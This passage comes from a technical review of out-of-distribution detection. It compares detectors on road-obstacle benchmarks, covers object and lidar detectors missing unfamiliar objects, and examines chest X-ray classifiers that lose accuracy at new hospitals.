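PixOOD compares small patches of the image with 1,000 stored prototypes per category. UEM, from *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* (2024), compares how well a pixel fits a model of known categories with how well it fits a model of artificial unknowns. LR, from *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024), applies a similar comparison to whole segments proposed by the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network. Maximized entropy trains the segmentation network to spread its probabilities evenly over the known categories when the input is an artificial unknown.

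The table gives results that Shoeb and colleagues collected. FPR95 is a false alarm rate here, counted over clear road pixels.

| Detector | Artificial unknowns in training | Obstacle track: AUPRC | FPR95 | F1 | LostAndFound-NoKnown: AUPRC | FPR95 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Yes | 0.95 | 0.08% | 0.57 | 0.79 | 22.6% | 0.59 |
| UEM | Yes | 0.94 | 0.10% | 0.43 | 0.81 | 1.5% | 0.47 |
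| LR | Yes | 0.92 | 0.20% | 0.78 | 0.84 | 100% | 0.73 |
| PixOOD | No | 0.89 | 0.30% | 0.51 | 0.85 | 4.5% | 0.44 |
| Maximized entropy | Yes | 0.85 | 0.75% | 0.49 | 0.78 | 9.7% | 0.50 |
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 0.16 | 16.6% | 0.06 | 0.30 | 33.2% | 0.10 |
| Ensemble | No | 0.01 | 77.2% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 82.0% | 0.03 |

RbA has the best pixel results on the obstacle track, but on LostAndFound-NoKnown it flags more than a fifth of the clear road. This is surprising, since LostAndFound looks much more like the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) reports that another detector, NFlowJS, has an FPR95 of 50.4% on the obstacle track but only 0.65% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. Because a detector can do well on one test and badly on the other, neither test alone is a safe basis for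 choosing a detector.

Such swings are possible because FPR95 depends on the obstacle pixels that are hardest to detect. If slightly more than 5% of all obstacle pixels score no higher than clear road, the threshold has to drop to the level of clear road, and a few overlooked obstacles can be enough to cause this. LR is the extreme case, with both an FPR95 of 100% and the highest F1 on LostAndFound-NoKnown. The Segment Anything Model sometimes fails to give an obstacle its own segment. The pixels of such an obstacle probably never stand out, so catching 95% of all obstacle pixels means flagging the entire road.

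Good pixel results do not guarantee good object results. On the obstacle track, UEM has a pixel-level AUPRC of 0.94 but an object-level F1 of only 0.43. The paper that introduced LR reports the same pixel results for UEM but an F1 of 0.67, so the two evaluations probably used different methods to turn pixel scores into regions.

Chan and colleagues' standard procedure deletes flagged regions smaller than 50 pixels. Without this filter, maximized entropy produces 758 false alarms on the obstacle track instead of 158, and its F1 at an overlap of 0.5 falls from 0.56 to 0.31. The procedure also uses the test labels to pick the best threshold, but a moving car has no such labels. Shoeb and colleagues criticise both choices and add that the filter may hide correct detections of very small obstacles.

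Softmax confidence and ensembles do badly on both tests. Because obstacles cover so little of the road, a random detector would have an AUPRC of about 0.003 on the obstacle track and 0.008 on LostAndFound-NoKnown. The ensemble's 0.01 and 0.03 are above chance but too low to be useful, even though Chan and colleagues scored it by mutual information, which is meant to isolate the disagreement between networks better than entropy does. A better network helps the simple scores somewhat. With features from the foundation model DINOv2, softmax entropy reached an AUPRC of 0.43 and 0.37 on the two tests.

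Papers from 2026 have not clearly improved on these results. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to reduce false alarms on sky and vegetation. Its detector had the best average over three tests, but on the obstacle track it did worse than RbA on both AUPRC (0.91) and FPR95 (0.6%). In July, *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) still described PixOOD as first on LostAndFound, although Hölle and colleagues list a higher AUPRC there for NFlowJS (0.89).

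### Training with pasted objects

The six detectors with the highest AUPRC in Shoeb and colleagues' obstacle-track comparison all use outlier exposure, which here means training on images with objects pasted into them. These objects usually come from COCO, a large collection of photographs, and belong to categories that Cityscapes does not have.

Training with pasted objects raised RbA's AUPRC on the obstacle track from 0.88 to 0.95 and cut its FPR95 from 3.3% to 0.08%, a factor of about 40. The gain in detecting whole obstacles was much smaller, with F1 rising from 0.50 to 0.57.

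The extra training can also make the network less accurate on known categories. In Shoeb and colleagues' experiments, RbA's training lowered the average overlap between predicted and correct categories by 2.5 percentage points. That loss may outweigh the benefit for a car, which encounters known objects far more often than unknown ones. UEM avoids the loss by freezing the main network and training a separate module on the pasted objects.

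A more basic objection is that the detector may overfit to the appearance of pasted objects. A cut-out can have the wrong lighting or unnaturally sharp edges, unlike a real tyre on the road. Shoeb and colleagues also ask whether an object still counts as OOD once a model has trained on similar ones.

Hölle and colleagues accept that pasted objects are a poor copy of real unknowns, and try to make the detector less sure of itself where the copy is misleading. They train a small classifier to separate the features of pasted objects from those of ordinary street scenes. The ratio of its two probabilities estimates how much more likely a feature is under the pasted objects than under the street, and serves as the OOD score. With standard training, however, the classifier gives confident answers even for features unlike anything it has seen. Their version produces an amount of evidence for each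 side, e₁ for unknown and e₀ for known, and computes the score as:

(e₁ + 1) / (e₀ + 1)

When there is little evidence either way, the score stays near 1 instead of becoming extreme.

With the same pasted objects, this change raised AUPRC on LostAndFound-NoKnown from 0.74 to 0.81 and lowered FPR95 from 6.6% to 1.2%. Hölle and colleagues stress this test because its boxes and pallets differ greatly from the COCO objects used in training. The result is good evidence that allowing for the mismatch helps, but it does not resolve the objection, since both versions were trained on pasted objects. PixOOD, which uses none, has a higher AUPRC on the same test (0.85) but also more false alarms (an FPR95 of 4.5%). Hölle and colleagues report only pixel measures and say their flagged areas are more fragmented than those of detectors that work with masks.

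*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* detects obstacles without pasted objects or retraining. It fills in the outline of the area that Mask2Former identifies as road and treats any gap within that area as a possible obstacle. CLIP then compares each gap with the 19 known categories, such as car, and the method dismisses the gap if CLIP is more than 80% confident in one of them. The method misses obstacles that Mask2Former mistakes for road.

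### False alarms per image and per minute

An obstacle-track image has 1920 × 1080 pixels, of which about 39%, or roughly 810,000, are clear road. With an FPR95 of 0.08%, RbA would wrongly flag about 650 of these per image. In one patch, they would form a square of about 25 by 25 pixels, roughly a third of the area of an average obstacle in the test. Spread over regions just large enough to survive the 50-pixel filter, they could make a dozen false obstacles. A developer can't tell from the pixel rate alone which of these a car would experience.

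Counts of false regions give a better estimate of how often a car would raise false alarms. At an overlap of 0.5, maximized entropy produced 158 false regions in 327 images, or 0.48 per image, and missed 177 of the 388 obstacles. A car that processes 25 images per second would process 1,500 a minute, with about 725 false regions if ordinary driving produced them at the same rate as the test. If each one stayed in view for a second, they would amount to 29 separate alarms a minute, or about one every two seconds, and a car that braked for each would be undrivable.

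LR would probably do better. If it missed 100 of the 388 obstacles, its F1 of 0.78 would imply about 60 false regions, or 11 alarms a minute under the same assumptions. A real system could also ignore regions that disappear after a few images, or check them with another sensor. But its developers could not use test labels to set the threshold. Chan and colleagues found that no detector performed consistently across road surfaces, and that cracks, leaves, gravel and wet roads could cause false alarms.

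The assumed rate of 25 images per second is de Martino and colleagues' target for a car or train. A reduced version of PixOOD processed only about 4 images per second on their embedded computer, but they raised this to as much as 75. RbA uses a network with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use.

These estimates also leave out everything beside the road. When de Martino and colleagues tested the smaller PixOOD on LostAndFound and scored only the road, its AUPRC was 0.87 and its FPR95 was 1.8%. When they scored the whole image, AUPRC fell to 0.002, close to chance, and FPR95 rose to 70.5%. Clear road makes up only about 15% of these images, so the detector must have flagged more than 80% of the pixels elsewhere. Some of those pixels may have been reasonable to flag, because LostAndFound has labels only for the road and the obstacles,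 and an odd object on the pavement would count as an error, but odd objects cannot fill most of a street scene. A car using this detector would need another network to find the road first, and could miss an obstacle which that network left outside the road area.

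## Object detectors faced with unknown kinds of road user

The segmentation networks above score every pixel, including those of an unfamiliar object. But a car also has to track each of the other road users separately, and for this it usually relies on an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. If the detector draws no box around an unfamiliar object, that object gets no score.

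### How an unknown object goes missing

Detectors such as the widely used Faster R-CNN first propose regions of the image that may contain an object. For each region, they compute a probability for every known category and one for "background", which together add up to 1. Detectors typically start with about 1,000 predictions per image, according to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025). Software then drops regions with low confidence in every known category and removes duplicates. Developers usually choose the confidence threshold that works best on known objects.

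A detector can fail on an unknown object in three ways. It may propose no region that fits the object, so the object gets no box. It may draw a box but give it a confident wrong label, as with the moose in Du and colleagues' example. Or it may propose a suitable region and then classify it as background.

An OOD score computed on boxes can only correct a wrong label, by changing "car" to "unknown", so it can't recover an object that has no box in the output. Lowering the confidence threshold would keep more boxes, but presumably also more false ones.

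The usual benchmark for this task, which Du and colleagues introduced, computes AUROC and FPR95 only from the boxes a detector draws, so pictures in which it draws none don't affect the score. When Montoya and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K driving images, it drew no boxes in 59% of the benchmark's pictures from Open Images, a large photo collection.

Montoya and colleagues then removed pictures that contained known categories and counted how many labelled unknown objects the detectors found. When the unknown objects resembled known ones, such as a fox for a detector that knows dogs, the detectors found about 14% of them. Nearly everything in the pictures was very unfamiliar to the driving detectors, which found about 3% of the unknown objects with confidence-based scores and 9% with feature-based ones. Objects that resembled known ones were easier to find, but the detectors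 were also more likely to give them a known label. The pictures are general photographs, so these percentages do not estimate how the detectors would perform on a road.

### Two remedies, and a test on real corner cases

Researchers first worried about detectors mislabeling unknown objects. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) describes how a network has to assign such an object to one of its known classes. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) formalized this problem as open-set object detection in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*. They tested detectors trained on 20 categories, including cows and horses, on pictures of things like elephants and clocks. Faster R-CNN reported a cow with a confidence of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93. The background class did not prevent these errors, because no training set can contain examples of everything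 outside the known categories.

Dhamija and colleagues wanted detectors to reject unknown objects. Later researchers also wanted detectors to locate these objects, as a car must. One way to do this is to score how much a region looks like an object of any kind. YOLO detectors compute an "objectness" score that their developers intended for known objects, but Dhamija and colleagues found that many unknown objects also scored high.

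Another remedy is to give the detector an "unknown" class. In *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024), a detector with this class correctly labels a goat as unknown, while Faster R-CNN labels it a cow. The open-set detector also sometimes reports unknown objects where there are none.

Both remedies require a definition of an object. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) argues that a detector can't find "any unknown object" without one, and proposes counting only unknown classes that belong to the same broader group as known ones. This would include an unfamiliar type of vehicle but exclude a mattress on the road.

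*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines a corner case as an object that blocks or is about to block the car's path and is either a new kind of object or an unusual example of a familiar one. It collects 5,937 of these from 1,500 real scenes in Germany, Singapore and China. Most are traffic cones or barriers, but there are also dogs and pushchairs.

Average recall is the share of objects that a detector finds, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well the box must fit. The best detector reached 12.8% on the corner cases, compared with 40.4% on ordinary driving images. Under the loosest requirement, an overlap of 0.5, it found 23% of the corner cases.

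Neither ignoring object categories nor adding an unknown class helped much. Faster R-CNN's average recall was 10.7%, and its region proposals alone, regardless of category, reached 10.6%. This suggests that the detector missed many corner cases before it classified anything. ORE, a detector with an explicit unknown class, reached 3.4% on new kinds of object.

These figures probably exaggerate how often detectors fail in traffic. Most CODA scenes come from a collection of a million. Li, Chen and colleagues used software to remove objects that an existing detector recognised, so the remaining objects were unusually hard to detect. Only about one scene in a thousand was included in CODA.

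### Painting unknown objects into street scenes

Synthetic outliers are a third remedy, but whether they help with missing boxes depends on where developers add them. Du and colleagues' VOS generates them in feature space, which teaches the detector how to classify a box but not where to draw one. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure and Transfer Learning* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) puts them in the image instead and trains the detector to draw boxes around them.

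When asked for objects that would be unusual in a street, ChatGPT listed 90, including penguins and printers. An image generator then painted these into photographs from NuImages, a dataset of driving images, either on empty road or in place of a known object. Because the generator sometimes painted a car instead, a second model, Grounding DINO, checked the results. It tightened the bounding boxes, deleted empty ones and identified 1,307 "unknown" objects that were actually cars. The final 10,702 images contained 15,604 painted objects, all assigned to a single extra class.

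The main measure is average precision (AP), which is AUPRC for boxes, averaged over the same range of fits as in CODA. On the obstacle track from the previous section, tightening the boxes raised AP from 1.3% to 46.9%.

The best versions reached an AP of 57.6% on the obstacle track (previous best 48.5%), 29.4% on RoadAnomaly (22.7%) and 39.2% on Fishyscapes (22.7%). The previous best results came from a detector that searches for objects named in a text prompt.

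In a second comparison, Ilyas and colleagues trained the detectors only on NuImages and counted the real unknown objects that each one found. For the detector without an unknown class, they accepted any box on an unknown object, whatever the box's label.

| Detector | Obstacle track: found | False boxes | RoadAnomaly: found | False boxes | LostAndFound: found | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
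| Known categories only | 25% | 144 | 61% | 6,772 | 29% | 3,932 |
| VOS | 3% | 17 | 40% | 2,359 | 17% | 921 |
| Painted objects | 85% | 471 | 57% | 1,222 | 65% | 2,565 |

The detector trained only on known categories drew no acceptable box for three-quarters of the obstacles on the obstacle track. No score computed on its boxes could have recovered them. Training with painted objects solved most of this problem, but about half of the resulting "unknown" boxes on the obstacle track were false, and two-thirds on LostAndFound. On RoadAnomaly it found slightly fewer objects than the detector without an unknown class, though with far fewer false boxes. (Some of the latter's false boxes were probably ordinary cars, since all its boxes counted as "unknown".)

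Results were much better for large objects than for small ones. On the obstacle track, the version with the highest AP reached 90% for large objects and 47% for small ones. On RoadAnomaly, the same version reached 61% for large objects and 2.5% for small ones.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested why detectors overlook unfamiliar objects. When they kept 2,741 of the painted objects in the images but removed their labels, AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0% to 20.0%. When they removed the objects from the images as well, AP was 25.8%. The detector had evidently learned from the unlabelled objects to treat such things as background. Ordinary driving datasets also contain many unlabelled objects.

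Twenty of the 90 kinds of painted object also appear in the test collections, but this overlap explains little of the result. Leaving those 20 out of training lowered AP by at most 1.5 percentage points for one detector. For another, it lowered AP on LostAndFound by 3.6 points, but leaving out 20 kinds that were not in the tests instead lowered it by 4.1. However, the detectors had already learned from large general photo collections, so not every "unknown" object was new to them.

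The extra class lowered the detector's average AP on known categories from 40.8% to 38.8%, with a loss of 0.9 points for pedestrians and 3.5 for bicycles. Bicycles were already rare, and the image generator had painted over more than a third of them. When trained with a quarter of the painted objects, the detector kept most of its ability to find unknown objects and lost almost no performance on known ones. Ilyas and colleagues compared training settings by their results on the test collections, so performance on a new road might be lower.

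### Unknown objects in lidar data

Many automated cars also carry lidar, which uses laser pulses to measure distances and produce a cloud of 3D points. The points are sparser on distant objects and cover only part of each object. This makes it harder to tell familiar shapes from unfamiliar ones, as Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) note in their review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*.

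Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, recorded 70 lidar sequences with unknown objects on the road. For 68 of them, they placed objects such as chairs, buckets and ladders on quiet roads, with spotters at both ends. They chose objects that do not appear in the training data. The other two sequences show objects they came across while driving.

Unknown objects make up a tiny part of a lidar scan. *ReinSeg* (2026) reports that 87,499 of the nearly 194 million points in the validation sequences fall on unknown objects, or about 45 such points per scan. The table shows results on the 51 test sequences. An object counts as found if the flagged points overlap it by more than half. The last column is calculated from the published recall and recognition quality (an F1 score for objects).

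| Detector | AP for points | Objects found | False objects per object found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 1% | 26% | 89 |
| Ensemble | 5% | 17% | 12 |
| Neural Distribution Prior | 61% | 26% | 1.5 |

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) present the last detector in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They create synthetic outliers by raising patches of the scanned road surface into irregular lumps, and adjust the OOD score to account for some categories having far more points than others. The detector's AP for points is more than ten times the ensemble's, yet it finds no more objects than the largest-logit score does. Its main advantage is that it raises far fewer false alarms. It found 50% of objects in the validation sequences, so its recall also varies greatly from one set of roads to another.

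Nekrasov and colleagues report average precision (AP), rather than recall, by distance and object size. The ensemble's AP was 8.5% at 10 to 20 metres, 3.4% at 20 to 30 metres and only 0.03% at 40 to 50 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 50 metres in 3.6 seconds, so an alarm that works only at close range leaves little time to brake. AP was 14.4% in sequences with large objects and 2.5% in sequences with small objects.

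### Whether occupied space is enough

A car may not need to identify an object, or recognise it as novel, as long as it detects that something occupies the space ahead. Two errors in the lidar studies support this argument. In Nekrasov and colleagues' data, a model confidently labelled a chair on the road as "other vehicle", but a car would still avoid it. In an example from Li, Xiang and colleagues, a model labelled an armchair as "road", so a car might drive into it.

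To find candidates for CODA, Li, Chen and colleagues removed the ground from lidar scans, grouped the remaining points into objects, and used camera images to discard background and known categories. This method did not need to learn what the objects looked like. They tested it on a part of CODA that they had assembled without it. At an overlap of 0.5, it found 24% of medium-sized corner cases and 45% of large ones, while Faster R-CNN found 7% and 8%.

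Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, build a detector around the same idea. They ask what a car needs to know about an object, and answer that it needs to know whether the object is "harmful" or "harmless", not its category. An object is harmful if enough of its base lies in a danger zone in front of the car. The zone is roughly as wide as a lane, turns with the steering angle and has this length in metres, with speed in metres per second:

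length = 2 × speed + minimum safe distance

The detector receives a camera image, a lidar scan, the car's speed and its steering angle, and has to learn the rule from labelled examples. Taha and colleagues trained it on 33,802 samples from CARLA, a driving simulator. They tested it on 6,351 samples that also contained 11 new kinds of object, such as barrels, hay bales and shopping bags. Their measure is again average precision, but they matched boxes by the distance between their centres.

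AP was 0.65 for harmful objects of new kinds and 0.35 for harmless ones. For harmful objects in the validation data, which had only familiar kinds, it was 0.79. Ignoring boxes that match no real object raises the AP for new kinds to 0.71 for harmful objects and 0.73 for harmless ones, but such boxes could make a car brake unnecessarily. The most frequent labelling error was calling an object harmful one or two frames too early, which is a fairly safe mistake.

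The result shows that a detector can locate unfamiliar simulated objects without identifying what they are. It is weaker evidence that detectors should look for "harmful" objects. The label depends only on an object's position, so a car could calculate it directly once it had located the object. Under this rule, a shopping bag in the lane is harmful, but a child about to run into the lane is harmless until they enter the zone. Taha and colleagues call the rule a simplified first step and acknowledge that harm also depends on what the object is. One of their examples is a heavy metal object that a car mistakes for rubbish and drives into.

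Finding occupied space is also difficult. Nekrasov and colleagues tried a standard program for removing the ground from lidar scans. It worked at short range, but at longer distances and on uneven roads it often labelled objects as ground or ground as objects. Li, Chen and colleagues removed everything near ground level to avoid clutter such as tin cans and small branches, but this could also remove a low but dangerous piece of metal.

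Detecting occupied space is therefore a sensible minimum for deciding whether to brake, and it helps when the detector can't classify an obstacle. It is not enough for choosing between braking, swerving and driving on. Ilyas and colleagues' single "unknown" class includes dogs, tyres and inflated plastic bags. A dog may run in either direction, a tyre will probably stay where it is, and braking hard for a bag could cause a rear-end collision. The car's software doesn't have to identify the object exactly, but it must determine whether the object can move by itself and whether hitting it would do harm.

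## Chest X-rays from other hospitals and machines

Most of the tests so far used unfamiliar images that researchers made, staged or picked out. With chest X-rays, researchers can study differences that already exist between hospitals, because several hospitals have released large collections of them. The best known come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, Stanford Hospital in California (CheXpert), a medical centre in Boston (MIMIC-CXR) and a hospital in Spain (PadChest). Researchers can train a classifier on one collection and treat another as images from a new hospital.

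### What changes from one hospital to the next

Hospitals use different machines and exposure settings, and they position patients differently. How the images were shrunk and adjusted for contrast before release also varies between public collections. Many films carry printed text or a letter marking the patient's left or right side. Staff use portable units for patients too ill to stand. The beam from a portable unit usually passes from front to back, which makes the heart look larger than on a fixed unit, where the beam usually passes from back to front.

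The patients and the labels differ too. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, selected comparable films from the four collections and found that people over 65 made up 12% of the NIH patients but 63% of the Spanish ones. Software extracted most of the labels from written reports and made many errors. Two radiologists checked 240 films from Boston and Stanford, and each agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels.

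A classifier can rely on such differences. Chest drains and breathing tubes are common in intensive care, so a model may learn to associate a tube with a disease instead of recognising the disease in the lung. This shortcut stops working at a hospital where tubes are rarer or where patients have them for other diseases.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran an early large test of how a classifier performs at other hospitals, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Later papers cite it as evidence that classifiers often do worse at a new hospital, partly because they learn features specific to the hospitals they were trained on.

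Rafferty and Rajan more recently measured a very large loss in performance. They trained seven kinds of network on each of the four collections to recognise findings such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. The networks' average AUROC was 0.88 on films from the collection they were trained on and 0.63 on films from the other three. Rafferty and Rajan used only back-to-front films, so the direction of the beam can't explain the difference.

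Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found a much smaller loss. Their convolutional network, trained on NIH films, had an AUROC of 0.86 at NIH and 0.82 at Stanford for the same eight findings. On a different set of findings, it scored 0.83 at NIH and 0.89 in Hanoi. Rafferty and Rajan's NIH-trained networks averaged only 0.51 on Stanford films, no better than guessing. Chapagai and colleagues tested on labels agreed by several radiologists, which probably helped. But noisy labels can't fully explain the gap, because Rafferty and Rajan's Stanford-trained networks reached 0.81 on the same kind of noisy labels. Moving to a new hospital does not by itself reduce a classifier to guessing, and the size of the loss seems to depend heavily on how researchers train and test the classifier.

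In both studies, decision thresholds worked badly at other hospitals. Chapagai and colleagues' network detected 42% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) at NIH but under 1% at Stanford with the same threshold, although its AUROC for oedema at Stanford was still 0.83. Rafferty and Rajan mostly saw the opposite error, with networks that called almost every film from another hospital abnormal. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds on a local sample. Rejecting individual films would not solve this, because the wrong threshold affects all of them.

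### Images that plainly do not belong

Images that aren't chest X-rays are the easiest for a detector to reject. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes a foot X-ray that a chest classifier labelled "No finding". Of four added scores, softmax confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance crossed their thresholds, but entropy did not. The system rejects an image if any one score crosses its threshold, so it would have rejected this one. This rule makes misses less likely but false alarms more likely.

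Training a classifier on examples of what to reject works very well here. In *A knee cannot have lung disease*, Wollek (2022) trained a chest X-ray classifier to reject everyday photographs and X-rays of other body parts. It then detected unrelated X-rays with an average AUROC of 0.999 across three collections. One collection had also supplied training examples, but the other two, of bones and of children's hands, had not.

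### Films taken from the wrong side

A side-on (lateral) film is harder to reject because it does show a chest. In *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025) trained a network to generate artificial frontal X-rays. For each new film, their method searches for the closest artificial X-ray and flags the film if a statistical test finds a significant difference between the two images.

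With the best of five settings, the method detected 95% of lateral films, with 100% precision and 97.5% accuracy. Accuracy with the other four settings ranged from 82.5% to 94%. When Karimi and colleagues reversed the task and looked for frontal films among lateral ones, the best accuracy was 92.5%.

All the films came from the Boston collection, so the method could not succeed by recognising another hospital. The 100% precision is less informative because the published figures imply equal numbers of frontal and lateral films, whereas a department would presumably see few films filed under the wrong view. Karimi and colleagues also do not report how many films they tested, so the false alarm rate could be well above zero. Some errors may come from wrong labels, since *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* found lateral films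 marked as frontal in the same collection.

Telling lateral from frontal chest X-rays is much easier than telling hospitals apart. A lateral chest has a different outline, and a simple edge-detection program was right 83% of the time in Karimi and colleagues' comparison. Two frontal films from different hospitals show the same anatomy from the same direction, so the 97.5% doesn't indicate how often the method would detect films from a new hospital.

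In *FRODO*, Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2019) tested a mixture of these easy and moderately hard cases. They measured the Mahalanobis distance of each new image in the intermediate layers of a network trained to find emphysema on NIH chest X-rays. The unfamiliar images were 14,821 X-rays from their own Dutch hospital, including heads, legs, lateral chests and frontal chests with much of the lungs cut off. The best layer gave an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.80 for softmax confidence. Lateral chest X-rays were the hardest to detect, but the method still detected about 90% of them.

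But every familiar image came from NIH and every unfamiliar one from the Dutch hospital, so part of the 0.99 may reflect the source, as Çallı and colleagues acknowledge. Good frontal films from the Dutch hospital would have been a useful control. If the detector had flagged those too, it would have been responding to the hospital and not only to the wrong view or body part.

### Ordinary frontal films from another hospital

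Chest X-rays contain enough information to identify which public collection they came from. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which of four collections a film came from, using only the image. It was right for 100% of Boston films, 90% of Stanford films and nearly all films from the other two. Guessing would give 25%. However, the network was trained on films from all four collections, while an OOD detector has to flag films from a new hospital without having seen any of them before.

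Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, unintentionally show how a dataset's signature can help a detector. They treated NIH films as familiar and four groups of PadChest films as "incorrectly prepared". One group was lateral films, another was films of children, and a third was front-to-back films, which are also common in NIH (38% of the films in Chapagai and colleagues' NIH test set). Cao and colleagues calibrated each detector on one PadChest group and tested it on the other three, so a detector could learn what distinguishes PadChest from NIH and use that to detect the other groups.

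Many detectors did well on this test. They also did reasonably well in a second version, where the familiar and the wrongly prepared films both came from PadChest, so detectors can recognise a different view even when the hospital is the same. But we can't tell from the first version how much of the result came from the view and how much from the hospital.

The same difficulty affects any comparison between public collections, because the machines, patients, labels and file processing all change at once. If only one collection's publisher compressed the contrast, a detector could separate the two almost perfectly without responding to anything clinical. A hospital using the detector would probably run its films through the developer's conversion software, which might remove that clue or add another. A high AUROC between two collections therefore does not show that the detector would recognise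 films from a new hospital once deployed, or that the difference it detects would affect a diagnosis.

Comparing scanners within one hospital removes some of these differences. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) does this by dividing PadChest by scanner, but it measures how a classifier's performance changes, not whether a detector flags images from the other scanner. The patients may still differ, for instance if one scanner serves the emergency department.

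*AdverX-Ray* (2025) describes a detector for changes in X-ray machine or settings. The paper cites as its motivation earlier research in which such changes lowered a classifier's F1 score by up to 6%. The detector examines small patches of each image, where differences in noise and sharpness are easier to find than differences in anatomy. Karimi and colleagues criticise it for missing abnormalities that affect the whole image and for performing poorly on machines that were not in its training data.

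Another common test is whether a detector can tell children's chest X-rays from adults'. *MaRS* (2026) treats adult X-rays as familiar and children's as a covariate shift, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* also tries to separate the two. A child's chest differs visibly in size and proportion, so a detector that passes this test may still miss adult X-rays from an unfamiliar machine.

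### Diseases absent from training

Unseen diseases are very hard to detect when the familiar and unfamiliar X-rays come from the same collection, because detectors can't use differences between sources. Cao and colleagues withheld four findings from training, including an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. No detector was significantly more accurate than guessing on either the NIH or PadChest X-rays.

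*Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Berger, Paschali and colleagues, 2021) ran a similar test within CheXpert. One classifier learned to separate enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs, and the unfamiliar films showed fractures. Another learned to separate lung opacities from fluid around the lungs, and the unfamiliar films showed fractures or pneumonia. The table gives the detectors' AUROC on these X-rays and on a standard test using small photographs.

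| Detector | House numbers among photographs | Fractures | Fractures or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Ensemble | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| ODIN | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best of these methods on photographs but barely better than chance on X-rays. When Berger and colleagues plotted the network's features, the fracture X-rays overlapped heavily with the familiar ones, much as dogs had with cats in Li and colleagues' experiment. The second test also requires a fine distinction, because pneumonia usually appears on an X-ray as a lung opacity, which was one of the familiar classes.

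ODIN did much better. It alters each image slightly, in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence, and then measures the new confidence. This assumes that confidence rises more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Berger and colleagues recommend ODIN as consistently good, but in tests by Cao and colleagues, no detector, including ODIN, beat guessing on unseen diseases. Karimi and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.47 for ODIN on COVID-19 collections, against 0.81 for a nearest-neighbour score. A hospital would need to test ODIN on its own classifier and films before relying on it.

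### Whether the flagged films are the ones misread

Failure detection, which flags a model's likely errors, would be more useful to a radiologist than OOD detection, because every film from a new hospital is unfamiliar to the model. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared nine scores on several kinds of medical image and found that those better at OOD detection were not necessarily better at detecting wrong answers on familiar images. None of the nine consistently beat softmax confidence at finding those errors.

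Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, extended this comparison to new hospitals. A silent failure is a wrong answer that the classifier gives with high confidence. To measure how well a system avoids silent failures, they discarded its answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and averaged the error rates of the answers left after each step. They pooled the Stanford, NIH and Boston films, and held out either Stanford or NIH as the new hospital.

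With softmax confidence, the average error rate was 15.3% on films from familiar hospitals and 23.1% on films from the new one. The best alternative, which averages several predictions made with parts of the network randomly switched off, lowered the error rate at the new hospital only to 22.1%. It also lowered the error rate when Bungert and colleagues artificially brightened the films, but raised it when they darkened them. The higher error rate at the new hospital does not prove that confidence became less informative, because the rate also rises if the classifier makes more mistakes.

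Chapagai and colleagues separately measured how well confidence distinguished correct findings from false ones. Between 47% and 66% of the findings their two networks reported were false, depending on the network and hospital. Ranking these findings by how far the network's output exceeded its threshold gave an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.69 at all three sites. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the convolutional network's findings reduced the proportion that were false from 57% to 42%. That reduction is useful, but far too small for anyone to trust the remaining findings without checking them.

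They also tested heatmaps, which show the parts of a film that most influenced the network. For several diseases, the heatmaps became less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, so they carried some information about the shift. But they did little to help find the films the classifier misread. Adding heatmap information to a confidence-based error detector raised its AUROC by at most 0.011. In Hanoi it made the convolutional network's error detector worse, because the relation between concentrated heatmaps and correct findings was the reverse of that at NIH.

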